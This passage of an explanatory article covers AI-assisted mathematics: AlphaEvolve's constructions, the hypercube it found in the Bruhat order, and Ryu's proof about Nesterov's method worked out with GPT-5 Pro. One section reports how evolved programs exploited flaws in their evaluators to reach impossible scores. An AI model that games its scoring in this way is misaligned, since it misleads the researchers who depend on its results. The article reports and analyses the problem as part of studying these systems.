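points. For p = 5 this is 31.25 + 21.875 − 0.125 = 53 of the 125 points. An older theorem implies that at least 39 are necessary.

The construction uses square numbers. In this system the squares are 0, 1 and 4, since 2² = 4, 3² = 9 = 4 and 4² = 16 = 1. The main part of the set consists of the points (x, y, z) for which both

x² + y + z + 1 and x² + y − z + 1

are squares. For each value of x there are three choices for the first expression and three for the second, which gives 9 points. When x = 0, the construction adds 8 more points, for a total of 17. The whole set therefore has 4 × 9 + 17 = 53 points.

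It contains the necessary lines because of a trick from school algebra, completing the square. Consider a line with direction (1, a, b), so that x = t, y = y₀ + at and z = z₀ + bt. Along this line the first expression becomes

t² + (a + b)t + (y₀ + z₀ + 1).

If the last bracket equals ((a + b)/2)², the whole expression is (t + (a + b)/2)², which is a square for every t. The second expression works the same way with a − b. There are two conditions and two free numbers, y₀ and z₀, so a suitable line always exists. This covers 25 of the 31 directions. In the other six, x doesn't change, and the extra points at x = 0 supply those lines.

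AlphaEvolve ran in generalizer mode here, and the evaluator averaged the suitably scaled sizes of the sets over many large primes. The result modestly improves on a known construction, which had p³/4 + 7p²/8 points plus an error term that could grow in proportion to p. The new formula replaces that error term with −1/8.

### From a program to a proof, and where the chain broke

AlphaEvolve produced a program, which didn't prove that the formula holds for every suitable prime. Georgiev and colleagues gave the program to Deep Think, a DeepMind reasoning system, which derived the formula and a proof. They then compared the formula with the actual sizes of the sets for several primes. A match gave them some confidence in the proof but wasn't conclusive. In one case they also used AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, to turn the argument into a formal proof in Lean.

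This worked in three dimensions because the proofs were long but fairly elementary. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with about

p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16

points, but the remaining error can grow like p^1.5. Deep Think's proof explained why. The exact size depends on elliptic curves, a type of curve whose number of points varies irregularly from prime to prime. So there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, and the proof was too hard for AlphaProof. With both automatic checks gone, the mathematicians had to go through the argument themselves. They did the same in five dimensions.

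They also found that, after a simple change of variables, AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional set matched one in a published paper except inside a three-dimensional part of the space. The team had not given AlphaEvolve that paper, but the language model might have been trained on it, so the match isn't clear evidence of independent discovery.

### How much hints mattered

Nikodym sets are closely related to Kakeya sets. A set is a Nikodym set if every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The team looked for small Nikodym sets in a plane over a number system with q elements, where q is the square of a prime. The plane has q² points, and mathematicians knew how to build a Nikodym set that leaves out about q^1.5 of them.

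Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q points. The team then reran the experiment and told AlphaEvolve that a set of the known size was possible, but not how to build it. It immediately began to leave out a number proportional to q^1.5 and eventually found several sets as good as the known one. For q = 101² = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that means leaving out about a million points instead of about 94,000.

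In three dimensions, the mathematicians took hints from the system instead. AlphaEvolve built a promising set from surfaces so complicated that Deep Think could not easily analyse them. The mathematicians replaced these with simpler surfaces, added some ideas from probability and obtained a better set than any previously known. Tao wrote a separate paper about it.

Hints about method also helped. Another problem is to find a long row of +1s and −1s in which the running total stays between −2 and 2, whether you add up every term, every second term, every third term and so on. The longest possible row has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached 200 by itself before progress slowed. When the team suggested rows with a multiplicative pattern, in which the 15th term, for example, is the product of the 3rd and the 5th, it reached 380 in the same time, about a third of the maximum.

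Georgiev and colleagues describe one experiment of each kind in these comparisons, so some of the difference could be due to chance. But across the project, they noticed that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it, and that it made the most of whatever advice it received while keeping to the gist. This is a reason to be careful with the word "autonomous", especially as the team included a Fields medallist and its members became better at writing prompts during the project.

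### Computing power and cheaper models

The team ran more careful tests on the problem about the sum of two random numbers, because the evaluator could score answers to it quickly. First, they varied the number of threads, which are searches that run side by side and share their best results. They averaged the results of 100 runs with 2 threads, 40 with 5, 20 with 10 and 10 with 20. Runs with 20 threads beat the previous record much sooner than runs with 2, but they cost more because they made more calls to the language model in total.

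They then compared a powerful language model with one that cost about 15 times less per unit of text read and 30 times less per unit written. Over 20 runs with the expensive model and 50 with the cheap one, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still cost far less overall. The cheapest way to beat the old record was to run the cheap model many times, for a few dollars. On the Nikodym problem, however, the cheap model failed to find the most elaborate constructions.

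Occasionally mixing in cheap, weaker models sometimes worked better than using only the best ones. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that the weaker models add variety, which is useful when an evaluator discards the bad ideas.

### Did encouragement help?

Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that AlphaEvolve seemed to work better with phrases such as "You can do this", and added, "We don't know why." A caption in the article presents this as a general finding that AI performs better with encouragement.

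The evidence that encouraging prompts helped is weak. The team's controlled tests compared numbers of threads and language models, but did not compare encouraging prompts with neutral ones. A fair test would run the same problem many times with each wording, because runs vary a good deal. Since the team was also learning to write better prompts during those months, the encouraging prompts may have been better in other ways too.

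The Nikodym experiment is not clear evidence that encouragement helps. AlphaEvolve's results improved greatly after a prompt said that a better answer existed, but the prompt also gave the size of that answer, which is mathematical information that "You can do this" doesn't provide. For now, the benefit of encouragement is an impression from experienced users, and it may or may not hold up in a proper test.

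### When programs exploited the evaluator

An evolutionary search keeps the programs that score highest, even if they do so because of a flaw in the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon", although it requires no intent. It happened on the first problem they tried, where the task was to find a function with certain properties. The evaluator estimated areas under the function numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a wildly irregular function for which these estimates were badly wrong, which made its scores impossibly high. The team later concluded that they should have allowed only step functions, whose areas are easy to calculate exactly.

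Another case involved finding the smallest share of all possible triangles that a network of points and lines can contain, given its share of all possible lines. The answer is a known curve made of arcs that bulge upwards. The team asked AlphaEvolve for 100 networks, plotted each one as a point, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and rewarded it for keeping the area underneath small. But a straight line between two points on an upward bulge passes below the curve, through combinations that no network can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and scored better than the theoretical optimum. After the team replaced the straight lines with ones that could never pass below the true curve, AlphaEvolve converged to the right answer.

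The team caught both errors because the scores were impossible. A flaw that makes a mediocre answer look good is harder to notice, especially when nobody knows the optimum. For one problem, the team wrote two evaluators, a fast one that used approximate arithmetic and a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions.

Even a correct score can mislead. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve seemed to beat a known growth rate when working with primes of around a billion. After studying its program, the mathematicians concluded that the advantage came from the relatively small size of the numbers and would fade as they grew.

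### "A day or two"

Gómez-Serrano said that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, but the team got comparable ones "in the span of a day or two" in fields where they were often not experts. The paper supports this on preparation time, since setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours. That figure excludes DeepMind's computing and the time the team spent learning to use the system.

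The paper partly addresses Tao's warning about a sea of unreported failures, because the team set out to report every problem they tried, including those they attempted only briefly. But the team also chose the problems, and most of them could be turned into a search for a high or low score. The 34% applies to problems of that kind, and little can be inferred from it about open problems in general.

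Tao told Quanta Magazine that current models are "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit", work that he called tedious and thankless for people. In the paper, the team similarly reported that AlphaEvolve did best where the right combination of standard ideas existed but nobody had spent the time to find it. They did not recommend it for problems that need deep new insights. They suggested that its failures could be useful too, since a problem it fails to solve is probably not easy.

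### What has beaten these records since

Others soon improved slightly on AlphaEvolve's results, as one would expect if those results had been relatively easy to find. The best-known case is the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 for circles in the plane and 12 for spheres in three dimensions. Nobody knows the answer in 11 dimensions, but AlphaEvolve increased the largest known arrangement from 592 spheres to 593.

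*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents raised it further on EinsteinArena, a website where agents can see and discuss one another's solutions. One agent took another's arrangement of 594 spheres, which still had tiny overlaps, and shrank the overlaps almost to zero. It then found that the numbers describing the angles between spheres were very close to whole numbers. Rounding them produced an exact, valid arrangement. The researchers had agents build on this and reached 604 spheres.

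By May 2026, agents had claimed new records on 11 of the site's 15 problems, and AlphaEvolve had held the previous record on 9 of those 11. One of the nine is doubtful because the new value, for 50 points spread out as far as possible on a sphere, only equals an older bound that Georgiev and colleagues had already listed as better than AlphaEvolve's.

| Problem | Aim | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | Later | Later value from |
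|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 | 604 | Bianchi and colleagues |
| Peak density for the sum of two random numbers | Lower | 1.50992 | 1.5032 | 1.5028609 | Bianchi and colleagues |
| Flatness of the density of such a sum (at most 1) | Higher | 0.88922 | 0.961 | 0.9626 | Bianchi and colleagues |
| Exponent comparing differences with sums in sets of whole numbers | Higher | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.173077 | Georgiev and colleagues |
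| Area covered by 128 thin triangles with different slopes | Lower | 0.11921 | 0.11481 | 0.10915 | Wang and colleagues |

People set some of the later records. The value 1.173077 came from mathematical methods closer to those behind the original record. On the flatness problem, AlphaEvolve first reached 0.8962 in a quick experiment, and two mathematicians then beat that with 0.9016. The team ran AlphaEvolve for longer, and it reached 0.961 with a step function of 50,000 pieces. The AI system in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) fell short of that record, reaching 0.959.

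Gains on the peak-density problem have become tiny. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) gives the range known before its work as 1.28 to 1.502862, so nearly all of the gap remained after several rounds of competition between AI systems. Better constructions can lower the upper end, but raising the lower end takes a proof.

It is also unclear how much the evolutionary part of AlphaEvolve contributes. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems and concluded that they are competitive. Wang and colleagues also beat AlphaEvolve's triangle record without evolving a population of programs. They gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which needed at most two attempts to write a single search program that improved on AlphaEvolve's area by about 5%. However, the model had the advantage of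 a prompt that included AlphaEvolve's record as the number to beat.

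## How did AI find a structure that nobody had asked it to look for?

Most of AlphaEvolve's records were small improvements, and mathematicians often found it hard to see why the new constructions worked. But in October 2025, Jordan Ellenberg, Nicolás Libedinsky, David Plaza, José Simental and Geordie Williamson used it to look for pairs of permutations with a large value of a quantity called the d-invariant. The pairs AlphaEvolve produced turned out to be opposite corners of enormous cubes in many dimensions.

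### Permutations, intervals and hypercubes

Three cards have six possible orderings, or permutations: 123, 132, 213, 231, 312 and 321. Mathematicians can measure how disordered a permutation is by counting its inversions, the pairs of cards in which the larger number comes first. 123 has no inversions, 213 has one, 231 has two and 321 has three.

In the Bruhat order, one permutation is smaller than another if you can get from the first to the second by swapping two cards at a time, with every swap increasing the number of inversions. For example, 213 is smaller than 321, because you can go from 213 to 231 to 321. Neither 213 nor 132 is smaller than the other, since both have one inversion.

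An interval consists of a smaller permutation, a larger one and everything between them. The interval from 213 to 321 also contains 231 and 312. If you draw these four permutations as points and join those that differ by one swap, you get a square, which is a two-dimensional hypercube. Each corner of a hypercube corresponds to a list of yes-or-no answers, and lines join the corners that differ in one answer. The interval from 123 to 321 contains all six permutations, so it can't be a hypercube, because the number of corners in a hypercube is always a power of 2.

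With four cards, the interval from 1324 to 4231 is a four-dimensional hypercube. It contains 16 of the 24 permutations, namely those whose first two cards include one card from {1, 2} and one from {3, 4}. Four questions pick out each of the 16:

- Does 2 come before 1?
- Does 4 come before 3?
- Are the first two cards in descending order?
- Are the last two cards in descending order?

For 1324 every answer is no, and for 4231 every answer is yes. All 16 combinations of answers are possible. To change one answer without changing the others, you swap two cards, which changes the number of inversions by one.

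Large hypercubes seem to be rare. Ellenberg and colleagues counted them among the permutations of seven cards. When the top of an interval has three more inversions than the bottom, the interval is a hypercube 93% of the time. For a difference of seven, the share falls to 5%. For nine, only 64 of 313,063 intervals are hypercubes, and for ten, none are. One might guess from these figures that the largest hypercube grows only in proportion to the number of cards.

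### Why they wanted a large d-invariant

The d-invariant roughly measures how complex an interval is. Formally, it comes from a coefficient of the Kazhdan–Lusztig R-polynomial of the two permutations, but it also has an equivalent description in pictures. You start by marking some of the lines in the drawing of an interval, and whenever two adjacent sides of a four-sided loop are marked, you mark the other two as well. The d-invariant is the smallest number of lines you can start with and still end up marking them all. It is 2 for a square, and for any hypercube it equals the dimension, because starting with the lines that leave the bottom corner is enough.

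The five mathematicians met at a programme at Brown University in September 2025, and they had different reasons to care about the d-invariant. Each pair of permutations, one smaller than the other, also defines a geometric space called an open Richardson variety. The d-invariant is roughly the number of independent ways to rescale that space without changing it. Mathematicians first thought that for n cards this could be at most n − 1, the number of rescalings that the space inherits from a larger space around it. *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (2026) connects the same ideas to Verma modules, from algebra. Williamson was interested because the conjecture about permutations that he had studied with DeepMind in 2021 led to a formula that builds intervals out of hypercubes.

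They wanted to know how fast the largest possible d-invariant grows with the number of cards, n. Checking every pair of permutations was practical only up to seven cards. By hand, they had constructed pairs with a d-invariant of 2n − 4 for even n and 2n − 5 for odd n, but they did not know whether other pairs could have a larger one. (The even formula can't be right for six cards, because it gives 8 and the exhaustive search gives a maximum of 7.)

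The problem suited a program search, because a computer can work out the d-invariant of any one pair quickly and reliably.

### FunSearch for ten dollars

The team began with a public version of FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor. The first program returned two unshuffled decks. The evaluator calculated d-invariants and gave a low score to output in the wrong format. The team mostly used a cheap language model from the French company Mistral, and the FunSearch experiments cost about $10 in total.

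Within half an hour, FunSearch found programs whose d-invariants grew like 2n, even when it scored them on a single value of n. One program evolved for 11 cards reached a d-invariant of 17, matching the hand construction. That program also returned three permutations instead of two, and the evaluator ignored the extra one.

For 13 cards, the same program reached only 13. A new run that started from it soon reached 21 by changing the starting point of a sequence from n/3 to n/4. Rounded down, n/3 is 3 for 11 cards, and n/4 is 3 for 13 cards. The mathematicians then tried different starting points themselves and found that 3 seemed best for every n. Their edited program gave 2n − 5 throughout, which equals the hand construction for odd n and is one worse for even n.

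### AlphaEvolve overnight

Ellenberg then asked Adam Wagner at DeepMind to try AlphaEvolve. This time the team used generalizer mode, and the evaluator averaged each program's d-invariants over every n from 10 to 50. The prompt gave the 2n − 4 and 2n − 5 records as targets to meet or beat. It also told the model that searching would not help with large n and that it should find a general construction. The prompt ended with "You got this! I believe in you!!!", though again nobody compared the prompt with a neutral version.

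After several hours the programs were beating 2n − 5 for most n, but the growth still looked like 2n. The team let the run continue overnight. By morning the run had produced a program whose d-invariants grew faster than any fixed multiple of n.

The run evaluated 3,000 to 5,000 programs and used two Gemini models, which would have cost about $70 at public prices. Ellenberg and colleagues gave these figures to show that individual researchers could afford such experiments. But the team still needed someone inside DeepMind to run AlphaEvolve.

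### What the program was doing

Most of the winning program did nothing useful. It contained an optimization routine that probably almost never ran, and a search through many recursive constructions that always returned the same one. Quanta Magazine reported that the program had about 50 lines of code, and that Ellenberg realised about five were enough when the number of cards was a power of 2.

The team wrote α(n) for the d-invariant that the program achieved with n cards, and noticed that

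α(2n) = 2α(n) + n.

With one card there is nothing to shuffle, so α(1) = 0. Doubling repeatedly gives

- α(2) = 2 × 0 + 1 = 1
- α(4) = 2 × 1 + 2 = 4
- α(8) = 2 × 4 + 4 = 12
- α(16) = 2 × 12 + 8 = 32

For n = 2ᵐ cards, the general formula is m × 2ᵐ⁻¹.

| Cards | Program's d-invariant | Hand construction (2n − 4) | Permutations in the interval | All permutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 24 |
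| 8 | 12 | 12 | 4,096 | 40,320 |
| 16 | 32 | 28 | about 4.3 billion | about 21 trillion |

The program therefore ties the hand construction at 4 and 8 cards and first beats it at 16. At 64 cards, it leads 192 to 124.

The smaller permutation in each pair comes from a simple rule called bit reversal. Take eight cards, number both the cards and the positions from 0 to 7, and write the numbers in binary with three digits. In each position, put the card whose digits are those of the position in reverse. Position 1 is 001, so it gets card 100, which is 4. Position 3 is 011, so it gets card 110, which is 6. The full deck is

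0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7.

The larger permutation is the same deck in reverse order: 7, 3, 5, 1, 6, 2, 4, 0.

### Why the interval is a hypercube

For 8 and 16 cards, the team noticed that the R-polynomial was a power of q − 1, as it would be for a hypercube. They expected a proof to be difficult, because it is usually hard even to count the permutations in a large interval. But they found an exact description of the permutations in this interval, which they call "dyadically well-distributed".

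With eight cards, a permutation is dyadically well-distributed if it meets two conditions:

- Divide the positions into four neighbouring pairs. Each pair contains one card from 0–3 and one from 4–7.
- Divide the positions into two halves. Each half contains one card from each of the pairs 0–1, 2–3, 4–5 and 6–7.

For larger powers of 2, there are more conditions of the same kind. You can draw the permutation as dots on a grid, with position along one side and card number along the other. If you then cut the grid into equal rectangles of any permitted shape, each rectangle contains exactly one dot.

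The proof extends the four questions from the four-card case. Each question concerns a block made by joining two neighbouring rectangles of the same shape, with sides that are still powers of 2. The block contains exactly two dots, and the question is whether those two cards are in descending order. Eight cards give 12 such blocks, four of each of three shapes, and 2ᵐ cards give m × 2ᵐ⁻¹.

Swapping the two cards in a block changes the answer for that block and no other. It also changes the number of inversions by exactly one, because no third card lies between them in both position and number. Every combination of answers corresponds to exactly one permutation. Any of eight cards could be in a given position, but one answer rules out four, the next rules out two more, and the last leaves a single card. So the well-distributed permutations match the corners of a hypercube.

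A standard test for the Bruhat order shows that nothing else lies in the interval. The test counts how many of the first few cards are numbered at or above a given value. If one permutation is smaller than another, none of its counts can be larger than the other's. In both 1324 and 4231, exactly one of the first two cards is a 3 or a 4. Every permutation between them must also have exactly one, which is the condition that defined the 16. The same argument works for larger decks if you count at the corners of each rectangle. A further argument with these counts shows that the Bruhat order agrees with the order on the hypercube.

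The result is close to the best possible. A hypercube of dimension k has 2ᵏ corners, each of which must be a different permutation. For 16 cards this limits the dimension to 44, and the team reached 32. For 2ᵐ cards, the simplest version of this limit is m × 2ᵐ, exactly twice the dimension the team reached. Libedinsky's plain-language account, *A Massive hypercube hidden in the Bruhat Order, Found by AI* (2026), calls the size "essentially optimal". The dimension does grow at the best possible rate, but the theorem doesn't rule out a somewhat larger hypercube.

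The mathematicians also extended the idea beyond powers of 2. With nine cards divided into threes, they got an interval built from six copies of the three-card permutations. The nine positions of any digit in a completed Sudoku form a permutation of this type, because each row, column and 3-by-3 box contains the digit once.

### What people had already seen

Before the experiments, the mathematicians had found a pair of eight-card permutations with a d-invariant of 12, the same pair that bit reversal gives. They noticed the binary pattern only after they had a program that followed it for larger decks, though they wrote that "in an alternate universe" they might have seen it without AI.

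The permutations were also familiar in another field. You can estimate the average of a quantity over a square by sampling it at scattered points, and the estimate is usually better if the points are evenly spread. The dots of a dyadically well-distributed permutation are one such evenly spread set. Specialists call it a (0, m, 2)-net and use it in numerical integration, including in mathematical finance. One of them counted the nets in 2002 and found 2 to the power m × 2ᵐ⁻¹, the number of corners of the hypercube. Nobody seems to have noticed that the nets form an interval in the Bruhat order.

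Ellenberg and colleagues searched the logs for signs that AlphaEvolve had drawn on that field. They found no mention of it, but they did find mentions of bit reversal, a standard idea in computing. Bit reversal was very likely in the language models' training data, so AlphaEvolve can't be credited with inventing the permutations, though their use on this problem seems to be new.

The logs also contained some earlier programs that used bit reversal and produced exactly the right permutations for powers of 2. They did badly at other sizes, and only two of the 41 test sizes, 16 and 32, are powers of 2. So they scored poorly, and the winning program did not descend from them.

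A better scoring rule could have saved them. The largest possible d-invariant never falls when you add cards, so the evaluator could have credited a program at each n with its best result for any deck up to that size. Suppose a program scored 32 with 16 cards, 80 with 32 cards, and 0 at every other size. Its average would be less than 3 under the actual rule but about 50 under the alternative, not far below the hand construction's 55.5. AlphaEvolve later returned to bit reversal with a program that also did well at other sizes, but another run might not have.

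### Was this a discovery by AI?

Ellenberg told Quanta Magazine that "we didn't ask AlphaEvolve to find big hypercubes" and that the team had not anticipated one. The prompt indeed did not ask for them, but the paper says that the team already suspected a link between large d-invariants and large hypercubes, and that the discovery was "not completely surprising". In his 2002 doctoral thesis, Nathan Reading had already asked how large a hypercube can be and found examples whose dimension grows like 1.5n.

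Libedinsky was struck by the notes the language model wrote as it worked. One referred to "a 'Crazy Ivan' maneuver", a submarine tactic made famous by a Tom Clancy novel. "If it was a human, it would be an extremely creative human," he said. Colourful notes are weak evidence of creativity, since a model can write them about a bad idea too. The program is better evidence because it contained a general construction that beat the best one known to five specialists, who had already had its eight-card case without recognising it.

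AlphaEvolve found the construction, but the program did not mention hypercubes or prove anything. Mathematicians chose the d-invariant as the target and asked for a general construction. Afterwards they picked out the few lines of code that mattered, recognised the hypercube, and proved that it exists for every power of 2. They needed only a few days to understand it.

Williamson told Quanta Magazine that the hypercube had been "sitting there for 50 years in front of our nose". Williamson (2026) said in a January lecture, *Can AI help us discover interesting mathematics?*, that "this experience was unusual" and that he knew of no other case in which AlphaEvolve had solved a problem for general n. The Kakeya sets that Georgiev and colleagues obtained for infinitely many primes are arguably another such case, but these cases are certainly rare. It is unknown whether AlphaEvolve would have done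 as well if the team had asked it for hypercubes directly.

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) had much less success with another problem about discrete structures. In *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, they used OpenEvolve to look for bijections, rules that match the members of two sets one to one. A bijection has to work for every member, whereas a d-invariant can rise a little at a time, so an evolutionary search can build on small improvements.

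### Twenty minutes instead of two weeks

For Williamson, the larger change was that trying things had become easy. His earlier work with neural networks had been a "real engineering effort", out of reach for most mathematicians without a background in machine learning. With language models, he told Quanta Magazine, he could do an experiment in 20 minutes that would have taken two weeks two years earlier. He added that "most of the time it doesn't work". But a mathematician can put up with many failures when each attempt takes only 20 minutes.

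By July 2026, about 80% of his research involved AI in some way, according to *Enter the centaur* (Thomas, 2026). He still thought that coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, were useful only to people who could already code to some extent. The hypercube experiment supports this view, since the team had to write an evaluator, edit programs and decide which parts of a long program mattered. In the abstract of his April talk, *Human-machine mathematical collaboration with modern AI*, Williamson (2026) also warned that unequal access to models and computing power could threaten "the fundamental democracy of mathematics".

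### What mathematicians did with the hypercubes

The hypercubes correspond to open Richardson varieties with as many independent rescalings as they have dimensions. For 16 cards, that means 32 rescalings, only 15 of which come from the surrounding space. Each open variety has a closed version, which includes its boundary. Ellenberg and colleagues asked whether the extra rescalings also work on the closed version, but left the question open.

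*Unexpected toric Richardson varieties* (Gorsky, Kim and Sherman-Bennett, March 2026) proved that they do. Its theorem covers every open Richardson variety with the maximum number of rescalings, and the hypercubes provide one of its infinite families of examples. *Torus actions on compactified braid varieties and polytopality of subword complexes* (Bossinger, Gorsky and Simental, September 2026) extended the result to all closed Richardson varieties. The two Gorskys are different mathematicians, and Simental was one of the original five.

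In October, Gao and Gui (2026) took a related question further in *Lattice Bruhat intervals are polytopal*. They studied intervals in which any two members have a unique smallest member above both and a unique largest member below both. Hypercubes have this property, but the six permutations of three cards do not. Gao and Gui proved that every such interval describes how the faces of some many-dimensional solid fit together. Their proof covers a much wider class of structures than permutations.

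## How did a language model that was mostly wrong help to prove a theorem?

In October 2025, Ernest Ryu used a language model to try to prove a theorem about an optimization method. He had no equivalent of the fixed code that scored everything AlphaEvolve produced, so he checked each of the model's arguments himself. Jang and Ryu estimate that about 80% of them were incorrect, but the work still led to a short proof of a statement that had been an open conjecture for about a decade.

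### Gradient descent and Nesterov's method

An optimization method searches for the lowest value of a function f. If f depends on two numbers, you can picture it as the height of a landscape. The gradient, ∇f(x), is an arrow that points in the steepest uphill direction at the point x, and it is longer where the slope is steeper. Gradient descent, which dates back to the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1847, repeatedly steps the opposite way:

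xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (1/L) × ∇f(xₖ).

The number L limits how quickly the gradient can change from place to place, and therefore how long a step can safely be. The function must also be convex, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. If a point on the graph of a convex function has no lower point nearby, then no point anywhere on the graph is lower.

In 1983 Yurii Nesterov published a faster method, which adds momentum. A simple version starts with x₀ = y₀ and repeats two lines:

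xₖ₊₁ = yₖ − (1/L) × ∇f(yₖ)

yₖ₊₁ = xₖ₊₁ + k/(k + 3) × (xₖ₊₁ − xₖ)

The first line is an ordinary downhill step. The second continues in the direction of the latest move, by a fraction of that move's length. The fraction starts at 0, rises to 1/4 and then 2/5, and reaches 97% by k = 97. Nesterov's own fractions come from a slightly more complicated sequence but behave in much the same way.

After k steps, the known bound on the height above the minimum is proportional to 1/k for gradient descent and 1/k² for Nesterov's method. Making the bound 100 times smaller therefore takes 100 times as many steps with gradient descent, but only about 10 times as many with Nesterov's method.

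Quanta Magazine introduced the problem through the training of neural networks, where such methods are central. But the functions in that training are generally not convex, so the theorem Ryu proved doesn't apply to them.

### What was open

The article also wrongly said that Nesterov could not prove that his method would "eventually converge to the optimal value", and that nobody else could for 42 years. The optimal value is the height of the lowest point, and mathematicians had known since 1983 that the heights approach it at the rate 1/k². They did not know whether the points x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on settle at a single point.

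If the landscape has a single lowest point, we can answer both questions from the heights, because in a convex landscape you can get close to the minimum height only by getting close to that point. It is harder when there are many lowest points, as in a valley with a flat floor, because the points could then get closer and closer to the floor while drifting back and forth along it.

The moves do get shorter, and a known bound on their length shrinks roughly like 1/k. But this isn't enough to stop the drifting, because the sum

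1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

grows without limit. A traveller whose steps shrink in this way can still cover any distance. For ordinary gradient descent, mathematicians had already proved that the points settle. The question was whether Nesterov's method gained its speed at the expense of this property.

*The Iterates of Nesterov's Accelerated Algorithm Converge in The Critical Regimes* (Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen, 2025) attributes the conjecture to the mathematician Hedy Attouch and co-authors, about ten years earlier. Quanta Magazine dated the problem to 1983, and OpenAI called it 40 years old, but that is the age of the method. By 2025 mathematicians had proved the conjecture in one dimension and for some special kinds of function.

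### Twelve hours over three evenings

Ryu had tried the problem a few times before. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT as research partner in mathematical optimization* (2026), he chose it for his experiment because it had been open long enough for others to have attempted it but seemed simple enough that a short proof might exist. "It's not the most important problem," he told Quanta Magazine, "but I know 10 people who would very much appreciate a solution."

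Ryu began with a simplified version in which the separate steps merge into a smooth path. He worked on it with GPT-5 Pro from eight o'clock until midnight on three consecutive evenings. The first proof it gave him contained a calculation mistake. Ryu corrected it, saved the parts of the proof that were right, and put them into the next prompt. The prompt grew as he collected more of these parts, and he told the model to try something else whenever an approach seemed exhausted.

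According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025), Ryu went through nearly a dozen approaches, some using tools from neighbouring fields that he might not have thought of. He found that the model was better at checking an argument in a new chat than in the one where it had written it, but he still checked the details himself.

On the third evening, the model suggested a way to restructure the equations. The suggestion was wrong as written, but Ryu noticed a useful feature in it and pursued that. He later said he had "more than triple-checked" the finished proof, and he had a student verify it before he made it public.

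Accounts differ on who put the proof together. Jang and Ryu credit ChatGPT with producing the final argument, while OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the model suggested several key steps but could not assemble them into a complete proof. By both accounts, Ryu decided which ideas to keep. He did not list the model as a co-author because he considered it a tool.

Ryu could tolerate ChatGPT's 80% error rate because, like Schmitt, he could ignore the bad ideas and keep the good ones. He estimated that the model made his search 3 to 10 times faster, but this is an impression, since nobody can rerun the search without it. He also said that he would have given up after three days working alone, but the rapid progress kept him going.

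### The proof

In the simplified version, X(t) is the position at time t, X′ is the velocity and X″ is the acceleration. The path obeys the equation

X″ + (3/t) × X′ + ∇f(X) = 0

and starts at rest. It describes something like a ball rolling downhill against friction, with the friction fading as time passes. The 3 comes from Nesterov's fraction, since k/(k + 3) = 1 − 3/(k + 3). Mathematicians also study the equation with other numbers in place of 3. They call this number the damping parameter, r.

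The proof shows that the path can't keep returning to two different places.

1. Earlier work had shown that the path stays within a bounded region. It must therefore keep coming back, at later and later times, arbitrarily close to at least one point. Such a point is called a cluster point. Because the height along the path approaches the minimum, f*, every cluster point is a minimizer, a point where f equals f*. If there is only one cluster point, the path converges to it and the proof is finished. So suppose that there are two, z₁ and z₂.

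2. For any minimizer z, define an "energy"

   E(t) = t² × (f(X) − f*) + ½ × ‖tX′ + 2(X − z)‖²,

   where ‖ ‖ means the length of an arrow. To see how the energy changes, first differentiate the expression inside the length signs. This gives tX″ + 3X′, which by the equation of motion equals −t∇f(X). After some cancellation, the rate of change of the energy is

   2t × (f(X) − f* − ∇f(X)·(X − z)),

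   where the raised dot is the dot product of two arrows. For a convex function the quantity in the outer brackets is never positive, so the energy never rises. It can't fall below zero either, since both of its terms are at least zero. It must therefore approach a limit.

3. Now write down the energy for z₁ and subtract the energy for z₂. The height term is the same in both, so it disappears, and so does the term with the square of the velocity. Let d be the difference between the squared distances to the two points:

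   d = ‖X − z₁‖² − ‖X − z₂‖².

   What remains is the linear equation

   t × d′ + 2d = H,

   where H is the difference between the two energies. Each energy approaches a limit, so H approaches one too. Call it H∞.

4. Multiply the equation by t. The left side becomes the derivative of t²d, and integrating from a starting time t₀ gives

   t² × d(t) = t₀² × d(t₀) + ∫ s × H(s) ds.

When t is large, H is almost equal to H∞, so the integral is close to H∞ × t²/2. Dividing by t² shows that d approaches H∞/2. The effect of the starting value shrinks in proportion to 1/t².

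5. Whenever the path returns close to z₁, d is close to −‖z₁ − z₂‖². Whenever it returns close to z₂, d is close to +‖z₁ − z₂‖². If the two points were 3 units apart, d would keep returning to values near −9 and near 9. But step 4 showed that d has a single limit. The distance between the points must therefore be zero, which means that z₁ and z₂ are the same point.

Boţ and colleagues called this proof "surprisingly simple". Ryu told Quanta Magazine that it "wasn't the most creative thing, not the most complicated", but not that easy either. He thought a top optimization journal could publish the result without the AI component.

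### Why earlier methods stopped at 3

Mathematicians had already proved that the path converges for every r above 3. The standard argument uses a similar energy with r − 1 in place of the 2 in step 2. The same calculation then shows that the energy falls at a rate of at least

(r − 3) × t × (f(X) − f*).

The total fall can't exceed the starting energy, so

∫ t × (f(X) − f*) dt ≤ starting energy ÷ (r − 3).

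For r = 4 the integral is at most the starting energy. For r = 3.01 the limit is 100 times as large, and at r = 3 the inequality gives no limit at all. The earlier proofs needed this integral to be finite, along with a second one,

∫ t × ‖X′‖² dt.

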